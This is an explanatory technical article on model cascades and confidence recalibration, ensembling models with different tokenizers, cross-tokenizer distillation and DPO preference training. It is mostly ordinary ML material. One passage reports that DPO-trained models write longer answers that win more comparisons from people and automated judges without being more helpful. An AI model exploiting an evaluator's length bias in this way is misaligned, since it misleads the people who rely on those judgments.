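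Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning doesn't reliably solve the problem after post-training. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models kept giving the same false answer in 68% of cases. A measure of how much the sampled answers varied in meaning had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones.

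### Passing questions from a small model to a large one

Confidence cutoffs matter most in cascades, which save money by sending each question to a small model first and passing it to a larger one only when the small model's confidence score is low. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) tested several rules for deciding when to pass a question on, using two of Google's FLAN-T5 models.

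The cascade passed too many long answers to the larger model when it used the summed log-likelihood, and too many short ones when it used the average per token. Length was somewhat useful as a signal, since the small model's longest translations often repeated themselves and were worth passing on, but the sum gave it too much weight.

Both scores can also hide one very uncertain word among many predictable ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried the lowest token probability in the answer and other quantiles of the token probabilities. They then trained a small network to combine these numbers and predict when the large model would be right and the small one wrong.

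The table shows how much each rule improved on passing questions at random, averaged over all possible shares of questions passed on:

| Task | Sum | Average per token | Lowest token probability | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +15.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +10.4% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | +5.2% |
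| French to English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +3.0% |

A simple rule can do worse than chance on one task and be the best on another. The trained rule was the most consistent because it learned from labelled examples what the token probabilities implied for these two models.

The trained rule also aims at the right target. A small model's low confidence is a reason to pass on a question only if the large model is likely to do better. If each extra call to the large model is worth c in accuracy, the best rule is to pass on a question when

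p(large model is right) − p(small model is right) > c.

Suppose the large model would get 80% of a group of questions right and the small model's raw confidence on them is 0.96. If the small model is calibrated like GPT-3.5 in the medical test, its accuracy is 55%, and passing the questions to the large model raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. If it is calibrated like GPT-4, its accuracy is 93%, and passing them on lowers accuracy by 13 points.

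### Recalibrating each model

The remedy is to use labelled examples to convert each model's raw score into an estimated chance of being right. Hao and colleagues do this with Platt scaling for language models. They average the logits of the tokens in an answer, multiply the average by one constant, add another, and convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. They fit both constants separately for each model, using answers already marked right or wrong.

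Next, they sort labelled questions into bins by the small model's confidence and compute how much more confident the large model is, on average, in each bin. A new question goes to the large model if it falls into a bin where the large model is much more confident on average. This decision doesn't require running the large model on the new question.

Hao and colleagues' results only approximately support their claim that calibration makes confidences comparable across models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MMLU exam questions, recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on new questions (the expected calibration error, or ECE) from 18.3 to 9.0 percentage points. With an average gap that large, a 5-point difference in confidence between two such models is weak evidence about which one is right.

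Recalibration can't add information that the raw score lacks. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave a confidence of 1.0 although it was wrong nearly half the time. If every answer gets the same score, recalibration can lower that score to the model's average accuracy, but the score still can't show which questions to pass on. A different training method lowered the model's average confidence to about 0.3, which the paper calls a faithful reflection of the model's limits. But the model's accuracy was about 58%, so it had become underconfident.

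*BaseCal* (2026) corrects a post-trained model's confidence without labelled answers by using signals from its base model, which is better calibrated.

Other methods choose the cutoff directly from an acceptable error rate. *UCCI* (2026) turns the score into an estimated probability of error and proves when a cutoff on that estimate gives the lowest cost. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the cutoff on confidence with a set of plausible answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The cascade keeps an answer only if the set contains no others.

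A guarantee of this kind covers the average over all questions. Suppose it limits the wrong answers that the small model keeps to 5% of all questions. If the small model keeps its answers to 20% of the questions, up to a quarter of those answers could still be wrong.

*RouteNLP* (2026) promises a limit of this form and sets a separate cutoff for each task and model from 500 labelled examples. But as the paper describes its rule, the cutoff is set so that about 95% of the good answers have uncertainty below it. This limits how many good answers the cascade passes on, but not how many bad ones it keeps, because bad answers play no part in setting the cutoff.

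*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead limits how often the cascade keeps a wrong answer from the small model when the large model would have been right. This limits the loss of accuracy relative to the large model alone, since the cascade loses accuracy in no other way. On 4,828 mathematics questions, half for setting the cutoff and half for testing, the cascade's accuracy was between 82.4% and 82.8%, compared with 82.6% for the large model alone.

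### When the questions change

In that test, the questions used to set the cutoff and those used to check it came from the same eight benchmarks. Hao and colleagues also split each dataset in two for their tests. Recalibration is less reliable when the new questions differ from the ones used to recalibrate. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it knew the answers to trivia questions. On arithmetic, code and story completion, its predictions still helped separate questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated.

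For example, suppose that at a raw confidence of 0.9 a model is right on 95% of arithmetic problems and 45% of questions about obscure people. If the labelled set contains equal numbers of both at that confidence, recalibration turns 0.9 into 0.70. If 90% of the questions at that confidence later concern obscure people, the model's accuracy on them all falls to 50%, but the recalibrated confidence is still 0.70. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can't detect the change, because their only input is the score.

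The change may also affect the two models in a cascade differently. If the large model's accuracy on these questions stays at 75%, passing them on now gains 25 percentage points instead of 5, but the cascade still acts as if the gain were 5. Calibrating separately for each kind of question would fix this example, if the system can tell the kinds apart. Otherwise, someone has to keep labelling a random sample of the answers that the small model keeps, and refit the conversion when their error rate changes. A new chat template also requires a refit, since the template alone nearly doubled Mistral-7B's confident errors. Monitors that set a threshold on the likelihood of whole texts need upkeep too.

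## How can models with different vocabularies be combined?

An ensemble merges the probabilities of several models into one distribution so that each model can correct the others' mistakes, whereas a cascade keeps one model's answer and ignores the other model's probabilities. Merging is difficult when the models have different vocabularies, because their next-token probabilities cover different sets of tokens.

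### Mixtures and products

A mixture is a weighted average of the models' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

mixture(x) = w₁ × p₁(x) + w₂ × p₂(x).

A product takes the weighted average of their log-probabilities instead, which amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities:

product(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the result add up to 1.

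Suppose two models give a finished string probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08. With equal weights, the mixture gives it 0.05. The product instead takes the geometric mean, √(0.02 × 0.08) = 0.04, and divides it by Z, the sum of the geometric means over all finished strings. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so Z is below 1 unless the models agree on every string. These models disagree, so the product gives this string a probability above 0.04. If Z were 0.5, that probability would be 0.08.

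A mixture gives a text a fairly high probability if either model does, while a product requires both models to give it a reasonable probability. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single model can rule out a text in a product by giving it a probability of zero.

### Finished texts and unfinished ones

Two models' scores are easy to combine once the texts are finished. Each model generates a few candidates, both models score all of them, and the system picks the candidate with the best combined score. The tokenizers can differ because each model splits a candidate into its own tokens and returns one probability for the whole string. The system also doesn't need to compute the normalizing constant Z, since it is the same for every candidate. But rescoring can only choose among texts that one of the models has already generated.

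To write a text together, the models have to combine their predictions at every step. Take models A and B from the first section, which split "tokenization" as "token, ization" and "to, ken, iz, ation". After "token", suppose A gives "ization" a probability of 0.50 and B gives "iz" a probability of 0.50. Both vocabularies may contain "iz", but the token normally excludes the continuation "ization" in A, which has a separate token for it, and includes it in B. If A gives "iz" 0.01 and B gives "ization" 0, matching tokens by spelling produces averages of 0.255 for "iz" and 0.25 for "ization". Both models predict that the letters "iz" probably come next, but the average splits that probability almost evenly between two tokens.

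### Mapping one vocabulary onto another

Several methods from 2024 nevertheless map the models' tokens onto a common list. GaC uses the union of all the vocabularies, while UniTE takes less computation because it uses only the union of each model's most probable tokens. EVA (*Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble*, 2024) learns a projection from one vocabulary to another, using the tokens they share as anchors. DeePEn describes each token by its similarity to anchor tokens and averages the models' predictions in that space. *AdaFuse* (2026) explains that DeePEn then searches for the matching probabilities in the main model's vocabulary. All of these mappings are approximate, and the methods require running every model and computing the mapping at each step.

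*When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second problem, which gets worse as the text gets longer. Suppose the ensemble chooses "So" as the start of "Sofia", but one model has "Sofia" as a single token. For that model, the text now ends inside a token, so its next prediction may be nonsense. The error then becomes part of the text that both models read, and they may repeat it.

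Yun and colleagues tested UniTE on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that split only 40% to 60% of common English words identically. On multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, UniTE raised accuracy on one benchmark from 68.9% to 69.4%. When the models reasoned step by step, it lowered accuracy, by as much as 29.4 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems.

Their remedy, SAFE, combines the models at selected positions only. One model drafts five tokens, and the others read the draft in a single pass. The method combines predictions only where every tokenizer has a token boundary and the other models don't sufficiently support the drafted token. The table gives average accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks:

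| Models | Best model alone | UniTE at every token | UniTE with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, Qwen2.5 | 82.9% | 75.1% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5, EXAONE 3.5 | 81.4% | 62.9% | 83.6% |
| InternLM3, EXAONE 3.5 | 82.9% | 80.3% | 83.1% |
| All three | 82.9% | 81.2% | 84.6% |

On the mathematics problems, SAFE combined predictions at only 4% to 5% of the tokens. It ran at nearly the speed of a single model, because only the drafting model has to write token by token.

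Tokenizer differences don't explain every drop in accuracy. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 split more than 99% of common words identically, but combining them with UniTE still lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.9 points, or by 1.8 points with SAFE. *AdaFuse* uses a similar idea to SAFE and combines models at word boundaries, where token boundaries are more likely to match.

### Keeping only continuations that agree

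*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine models without mapping one vocabulary to another. Each model proposes tokens from its own vocabulary, and the method accepts a pair of tokens only if one of the resulting texts begins with the other.

For "tokenization", A might propose "token" and B "to". These agree, so the method accepts both. A is now ahead, so it pauses while B adds "ken". Then A proposes "ization" and B "iz", which also agree, and A pauses again while B adds "ation".

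The method searches pairs of tokens in order of their combined score until it finds a pair that agrees. The agreement check is exact and requires no training. The method looks for a text that scores well in both models rather than sampling from a mixture or product of them. If the models score tokens very differently, the search may have to check many pairs. Wicks and colleagues therefore tested the method on translation, where the source sentence leaves fewer acceptable continuations.

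In English to German translation, combining two language models, Tower and Llama 3.1 8B, improved on the better of the two by 1.4 BLEU points. Results for other target languages were mixed:

| Models | Target language | BLEU alone | BLEU combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, Llama 3.1 | Czech | 14.1, 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Tower, Llama 3.1 | Ukrainian | 6.1, 20.3 | 22.4 |
| NLLB, Tower | Spanish | 43.2, 41.0 | 44.4 |
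| NLLB, Tower | Czech | 26.8, 14.1 | 24.0 |
| NLLB, Llama 3.1 | Czech | 26.8, 19.6 | 25.3 |

Wicks and colleagues found that weak models usually drag down strong ones, but the Ukrainian result is an exception despite the large gap in quality between the models. Whether the models agree on the best translation may matter more. Two of their own models that combined well ranked the same translation first 86% of the time, compared with 55% for two public models that combined slightly badly. Results were less favourable on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, so some of the BLEU gains may not reflect better translations.

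### Converting each model to bytes

Converting each model's predictions to next-byte probabilities, as described earlier, gives all models the same 256 candidates, plus the end of the text. After "token", A's probability for "ization" and B's for "iz" both count toward the byte "i". If the probabilities of all tokens starting with "i" add up to 0.60 in A and 0.52 in B, their equally weighted average is 0.56.

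Phan and colleagues averaged the byte probabilities of the two best models on each benchmark. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, averaged three small base models. The first four rows below come from Phan and colleagues and the rest from Hayase and colleagues:

| Test | Models | Accuracy alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Yi-1.5-6B, Mistral-7B | 63.4%, 62.1% | 65.4% |
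| HumanEval (Python) | Yi-Coder-1.5B, CodeLlama-13B | 38.4%, 35.8% | 42.1% |
| MBPP (Python) | Yi-Coder-1.5B, CodeLlama-13B | 53.6%, 47.6% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yi-1.5-6B, Mistral-7B | 61.5%, 39.0% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo2-1B, Llama-3.2-1B | 72.7%, 62.8%, 51.0% | 75.5% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | Same three | 68.9%, 64.3%, 65.8% | 71.9% |
| SQuAD (reading) | Same three | 84.5%, 80.2%, 69.4% | 83.6% |
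| TriviaQA (trivia) | Same three | 38.9%, 53.5%, 44.3% | 52.6% |

The gains are real but small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 3.7 points means the ensemble solved about six more. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the ensemble was slightly worse than its best member, by less than the margin of error. It was clearly worse only on GSM8K, where one model was far better than the other.

Hayase and colleagues' ByteSampler ignores non-canonical token sequences, as the earlier conversion does, but loses little in practice. OLMo2-1B scored 0.85 bits per character on English text with its own tokens and 0.87 after conversion.

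The main drawback of byte-level ensembles is that they are slow, because an average token has about four bytes and each byte takes a separate step. ByteSampler generated bytes 2.7 times as fast as the method of Phan and colleagues. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) shows how to take longer steps by converting each model to a vocabulary of all the tokens the models share. In theory, this conversion preserves each model's distribution over texts exactly, but the practical algorithm is approximate. Ensembles in this common vocabulary were about as accurate as byte-level ones and faster.

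Hayase and colleagues also used byte probabilities for a product with a negative weight, called proxy-tuning. It multiplies a large base model's probabilities by those of a small post-trained model, then divides by those of the small model's own base version:

combined probability ∝ p(large base) × p(small post-trained) / p(small base).

The ratio transfers the effect of post-training to the large model without changing its weights. With Llama 3.1 8B as the large model and two OLMo2 1B models, the combination reached 76.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 55.3% for the large model alone and 51.9% for the small post-trained model. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, the combination only matched the small post-trained model, at 33.5%.

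### One step at a time or the whole text

Shared bytes make models' predictions comparable at each step, but combining the predictions step by step can still give a different result from combining the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose two models complete "My favourite scientist is". Both write "Carl" next with probability 0.4 and "a" with probability 0.6. After "Carl", both continue with "Sagan". After "a", the first model writes "physicist" with probability 0.9 and "novelist" with probability 0.1, and the second does the reverse.

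| Text | First model | Second model | Geometric mean | Product of whole texts | Product at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 53% | 40% |
| a physicist | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 24% | 30% |
| a novelist | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 24% | 30% |

The step-by-step product chooses "a" before the models disagree. When they disagree at the next word, the geometric means are only 0.3 each, but renormalizing raises them to 0.5, which removes the penalty for disagreement.

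Chan and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for physicists who were also authors. The step-by-step product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." On 200 completions, the whole-text product had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's answers to a prompt that asked for both at once, compared with 0.09 for the step-by-step product.

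They correct this with sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several texts in parallel and keeps a weight for each. When renormalization scales up the probabilities and would hide a disagreement, the method lowers the text's weight by the same factor. In the example, texts that start with "a" get a weight of 0.6 at the second word, which restores the correct 53% for "Carl Sagan". From time to time, the method drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones. The result approaches the true product as the number of texts grows.

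With ten texts at a time, a byte-level product of Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 sorted 44.2% of word lists correctly, compared with 37.1% and 26.2% for the models alone and 33.6% for their mixture. But on another task, the byte-level version took 76 to 155 seconds per answer, while a single model took about 0.3 seconds. Products also didn't help when Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the same model on MMLU, where none of their methods beat the better prompt for any of the three models.

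A mixture also behaves differently depending on whether it combines whole texts or single tokens. Sampling from a mixture of whole texts is the same as picking one model at random and letting it write everything. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling from a fixed-weight average of next-token probabilities is the same as picking a model at random for every token. Only the chosen model has to run at each step, after processing the tokens the others wrote. This made generation 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running every model. For models with different vocabularies, Fu and colleagues use UniTE's mapping, so their method has the same approximations. The shortcut doesn't work for products, which need every model's probabilities, or for systems that always choose the most probable token.

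### When an average beats its best member

Chan and colleagues prove that a mixture's expected accuracy can't exceed that of its best member. Suppose one model answers correctly 60% of the time and another 40%. If a mixture picks one of them with equal probability to generate each whole text, its sampled answers are correct 50% of the time. Chan and colleagues use this result to explain why averaging methods do badly when one model is much better than the other.

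The proof doesn't rule out the gains in the byte-level experiments, because it covers only answers sampled from a mixture of whole texts. A system that picks the most probable answer can do better. Suppose two models answer two questions, each with two options. The first model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.3 on the other, and the second model does the reverse. Each model picks the correct option on only one question, but their average gives it 0.6 on both, so the ensemble gets both right. Sampling from the average would be right only 60% of the time, the same as sampling from either model alone. Averaging therefore helps most when the models make different mistakes and are less confident when they are wrong.

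### Setting the weights

Most of these experiments weighted the models equally, but equal weights don't always give models equal influence. Wicks and colleagues divide each model's log-likelihood by its number of tokens before averaging. For "tokenization", this divides A's log-likelihood by two and B's by four, so an extra bit in A's code length changes the score twice as much as an extra bit in B's. Dividing both by the number of bytes would avoid this.

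Overconfidence can also give one model too much influence, especially when the models' probabilities are multiplied. Suppose the first model gives options X and Y probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The second gives them 0.01 and 0.99, although its answers at that confidence are right only 75% of the time.

| Combination with equal weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.87 |
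| Mixture after recalibrating the second model to 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Product after the same recalibration | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the mixture, X keeps at least half the probability that the first model gave it, whatever probability the second model assigns. In a product, a low enough probability from the second model can bring X arbitrarily close to zero. Recalibration removes most of the difference in this example.

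Another approach sets the weights by how well each model predicted the text so far. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the probability the model gave that text, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two models start with equal weights and give the text probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, their new weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If they then give the next byte probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Updating the weights at every byte gives the same result as averaging the models' probabilities for the whole text using the starting weights. With two models and equal starting weights, the mixture's code length for the entire text is at most 1 bit longer than the better model's, because the mixture gives the text at least half the probability that model does.

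The rule works only if both models have scored the same string. Suppose A has scored the tokens "token" and "ization" with a joint probability of 1/256, while B has scored only "to" and "ken", with a joint probability of 1/16. Comparing these numbers would give B 16 times A's weight only because B hasn't scored "ization" yet. Both models gave "token" a probability of 1/16, so their weights should still be equal.

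Weights based on loss per token have a similar fault. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a method that weights models by the inverse of their cross-entropy. If this is the loss per token, then on "tokenization" A gets a weight of 1/3 for its 4 bits per token and B gets 2/3 for its 2 bits per token, although both models give the word the same probability.

Bayesian weights also concentrate quickly on one model. A lead of 0.05 bits per byte grows to 50 bits over 1,000 bytes, which makes one model's weight about 10^15 times the other's. If a document then switches from code to prose, the model that is better at prose has almost no influence until it has made up the deficit. Weights based only on recent text would adapt faster, but they would no longer follow Bayes' rule for the whole text.

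A model that predicts the wording of a mathematics problem well may still be bad at solving it. For tasks like this, developers can instead choose the weights by accuracy on examples with known answers. In the GSM8K experiment, giving Yi all the weight would have scored 61.5%, almost 6 points more than weighting the models equally.

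## What breaks when a training loss compares likelihoods?

A training loss compares likelihoods millions of times and adjusts the model after each batch, so a systematic error ends up in the model's behaviour, whereas a bad comparison in an ensemble affects only one answer. Distillation compares a model's probabilities with another model's, preference training with a reference model's, and reinforcement learning with those of an earlier copy of the same model. Even the comparison with an earlier copy can go wrong, because the trainer may receive the same text split into different tokens from those the copy used.

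### Why the usual distillation loss needs one vocabulary

In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities of a teacher, which is usually larger. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible every alternative was. If q is the teacher's next-token distribution and p is the student's, the usual loss at each position is

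KL(q‖p) = the sum over all tokens v of q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v)).

The formula requires both models to have a probability for the same token v after the same text. Model B from the first section has no token for "ization", so if model A teaches B and the missing probability is treated as zero, the loss is infinite whatever B predicts. The positions don't match either, since A makes its second prediction after "token" and B makes its second after "to".

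Large gaps between vocabularies are common. Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, report that the vocabulary of Bloomz contains only 30% of Mistral's. Their solution, universal logit distillation (ULD), ignores which token each probability belongs to. It sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest, pads the shorter list with zeros, and adds up the differences:

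ULD term = the sum over ranks i of |i-th largest p − i-th largest q|.

Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and "Nice" 0.1, while the student gives "Lyon" 0.7, "Paris" 0.2 and "Nice" 0.1. The sorted probabilities are identical, so the ULD term is zero even though the student ranks "Lyon" first. The term only trains the student to match the shape of the teacher's distribution. The student has to learn which tokens should be likely from the ordinary next-token loss, which ULD adds on text that the teacher wrote. ULD also pairs tokens by position, so in "tokenization" it compares A's prediction after "token" with B's prediction after "to".

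ULD still helped in the first experiments. Across six pairs of teachers and small students, it raised the average score on SQuAD, a reading test, to 74.3, from 72.0 with training on the teacher's text alone. It also raised the average on each of the other four tasks, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Later tests have been less favourable, and in some of them ULD did worse than training without a teacher.

### Matching chunks of text

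*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) presents ALM, a method that compares the probabilities of chunks of text instead of tokens. ALM cuts the text wherever both tokenizers have a boundary. In "tokenization", A's "token" lines up with B's "to" and "ken", and A's "ization" with B's "iz" and "ation". Multiplying the token probabilities within each chunk gives each chunk a probability of 1/16 under both models, so the loss is zero, as it should be for two models that predict the word equally well.

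A full KL divergence would also need the probability of every other chunk that could have come next, and there are infinitely many. ALM therefore distinguishes only two outcomes, the observed chunk and anything else. In its simplest form, with q and p now standing for the two models' probabilities of the chunk, the loss is

q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The drawback is that the student no longer learns how the teacher divides its probability among the alternatives. The tokenization bias described earlier also affects chunks. ALM reduces it by multiplying each chunk's probability by the probability that a new word starts next, a correction similar to the one Pimentel and Meister derived for words.

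In one test, an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks:

| Training of the small model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher's training text only | 51.7% |
| With DSKD, an earlier distillation method | 50.3% |
| With MinED, another earlier method | 49.8% |
| ALM only | 52.6% |
| ALM and training text | 53.3% |

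The teacher scored 74.6%. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the gain over plain text is modest. But both earlier methods did worse than using no teacher probabilities. ALM did better at moving a model to a new tokenizer, with the original model as teacher. When a Gemma model switched to Qwen's tokenizer, its average score fell from 58.0 to 55.1 with ALM and to 51.6 with ordinary training.

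### How a student loses its numbers

GOLD, a later method, is meant to recover the information about alternatives by applying the KL divergence to tokens that both vocabularies contain and ULD's sorted comparison to the rest. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) found that this can ruin a student's arithmetic. Llama 3 has single tokens for all 1,100 two- and three-digit numerals, such as "201", while Qwen3 splits them into digits. With Qwen as the teacher and Llama as the student, none of those numerals is in the shared set.

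The sorted comparison then matches numerals with unrelated tokens of similar rank. The softmax also makes the student's token probabilities sum to one, so raising the probabilities of the shared tokens lowers those of the numerals. The student scored 2.6% on GSM8K, compared with 12.9% after distillation from a weaker teacher with the same tokenizer.

X-Token fixes this by mapping each student token onto the teacher's tokens. It assigns "201" mostly to the teacher's "2", the token the teacher would have to predict next, with much smaller weights on "0" and "1". In a separate test with an OLMo student, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 4.1% with GOLD to 32.8%. X-Token has a second version for cases where the vocabularies share the important tokens, so users have to check the vocabularies to choose a version.

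Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, avoid that choice by comparing a list of outcomes that both models can express. If the text contains "120", which is one token for the student and "1, 2, 0" for the teacher, the method keeps the teacher's "1, 2" fixed and varies the last digit. This gives ten shared outcomes from "120" to "129", and one more outcome collects all the remaining probability. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks for students with about a billion parameters:

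| Training | Llama student, Qwen teacher | Llama student, Phi teacher | Gemma student, Qwen teacher | Gemma student, Phi teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 30.8 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| ULD | 29.2 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| ALM | 31.9 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| GOLD | 31.0 | 35.0 | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| X-Token | 32.5 | 35.2 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| CSD | 33.8 | 35.8 | 27.7 | 29.0 |

ULD did worse than training without a teacher in three of the four settings. With GOLD, both Gemma students scored zero on a Python benchmark. CSD did best throughout and also beat distillation from a larger model of the student's own family (31.0 for Llama and 26.5 for Gemma). X-Token and CSD come from largely the same group, so an independent comparison would be useful.

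### When more supervision makes the student worse

Many recent methods use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them, so the student gets feedback on the kinds of text it produces. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that text the two models can compare directly. In three pairs of models whose vocabularies overlapped by only 39% to 65%, between 86% and 97% of the student's tokens lined up exactly with a single teacher token. At those positions, tokens found in both vocabularies held about 99% or more of each model's probability.

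Hou and colleagues first trained only on the exact matches, then added a loss for the remaining chunks equal to the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities. They tried six weights for this loss on each of the three pairs, and all 18 settings lowered average accuracy, by 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points. The added loss pushed the student's parameters in directions almost unrelated to those of the main loss, and sometimes opposed to them.

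Chunk probabilities can still be useful, since ALM and CSD gain from them. The squared error may be part of the problem. If the teacher gives a chunk a probability of 0.0001 and the student gives it 0.000001, the squared difference between their natural logs is about 21, while ALM's simplest loss is below 0.001. Squared errors can let very improbable chunks dominate training. The experiment also didn't include ALM or CSD. But CSD has a similar limit, since adding every available alternative for chunks with several tokens on both sides slightly lowered its average scores and made each training step take about three to four times as long.

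*SimpleOPD* (2026) uses the teacher's log-probabilities only where tokens match exactly. Elsewhere it substitutes the student's own log-probability, so those tokens carry no signal from the teacher.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, instead convert nearly all of the teacher's predictions. Their method gives each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it starts with. If A is the teacher and gives "ization" 0.50 and "iz" 0.01, B's target for "iz" is 0.51. Averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, the method beat the best earlier alternative they tested by 3.7 to 6.6 points, but only after they had corrected two failures:

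- Reasoning models write a marker when they finish thinking. The student had a single token for it, while the teacher spelled it in three. Almost no single teacher token began with the whole marker, so the target probability was close to zero and training taught the student not to stop reasoning. Multiplying the teacher's probabilities for the three pieces fixes the target.
- Programs contain long runs of spaces, which tokenizers cut into different lengths. Training on these positions taught one student the teacher's way of cutting spaces and reduced the share of its programs that passed their tests from 49% to 9%. Leaving out positions with only spaces or tabs prevented the collapse.

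*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) avoids the token mapping by training on byte probabilities, which requires adding a byte-level output to the student.

### Preference training and its reference model

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the trained model π with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. For each response, it computes

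log-ratio = log π(response) − log π_ref(response),

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The loss for the pair is

margin = β × (log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of rejected response)

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin)).

The constant β controls how far the model can move from the reference. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios in nats, typical cases look like this:

| Case | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
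|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After some training | +5 | −5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Same change per token, responses twice as long | +10 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Both responses less likely | −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

The formula comes from a goal stated for whole responses: earn a high reward r without moving far from the reference. The model that does this best gives a response y the probability

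π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β × log-ratio(y) + β × log Z. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin.

This derivation does not involve tokens, so the reference model can use a different tokenizer and return one total log-likelihood for each response. The margin is still meaningful as long as both models score the same text and treat the end of the response the same way.

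However, a different reference changes what the model learns. Suppose the trained model initially assigns log-likelihoods of −100 to the preferred response and −120 to the rejected one, while the reference assigns −130 and −110. The log-ratios are +30 and −10, so the margin is already 4.0 and the loss is 0.018 before any training. Because a pair's influence is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), this pair has about 1/28 of the influence it would have if the reference were a frozen copy of the model. Training concentrates on pairs where the reference favours the preferred response more strongly than the model does. The reference also pulls the model toward its own style, because π_ref is part of the target.

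Per-token terms can't be compared directly when the models use different tokenizers. If the trained model is A and the reference is B, their likelihood ratio for the whole word "tokenization" is 1, which correctly shows no difference. Dividing their first-token probabilities gives 1/4, but this compares "token" with "to". Per-token averages fail for the same reason that perplexities do. Any variant of DPO that weights, clips or averages the ratios of individual tokens therefore needs a conversion first. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) provides one by computing the likelihood that a model gives to another tokenizer's token sequence. It names preference training across tokenizers as a related problem for future work.

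### Why preference training makes answers longer

DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens, so length affects the margin even when both models share a tokenizer. In the table, doubling the length at the same change per token raises the margin from 1.0 to 2.0. Similarly, the average change needed to reach a log-ratio of 5 falls from 0.05 nats per token for a 100-token response to 0.025 for a 200-token response. If the preferred responses in the data tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss partly by becoming more likely to write long answers.

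*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO models write much longer answers, including lengths rare in the training data. People and automated judges often prefer longer answers, so a wordier model can win more comparisons without being more helpful. Park and colleagues reduced the effect by adding a length-difference term to the margin.

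SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), changes the score itself. It drops the reference model and uses the average log-likelihood per token:

margin = β × (average for preferred response − average for rejected response) − γ,

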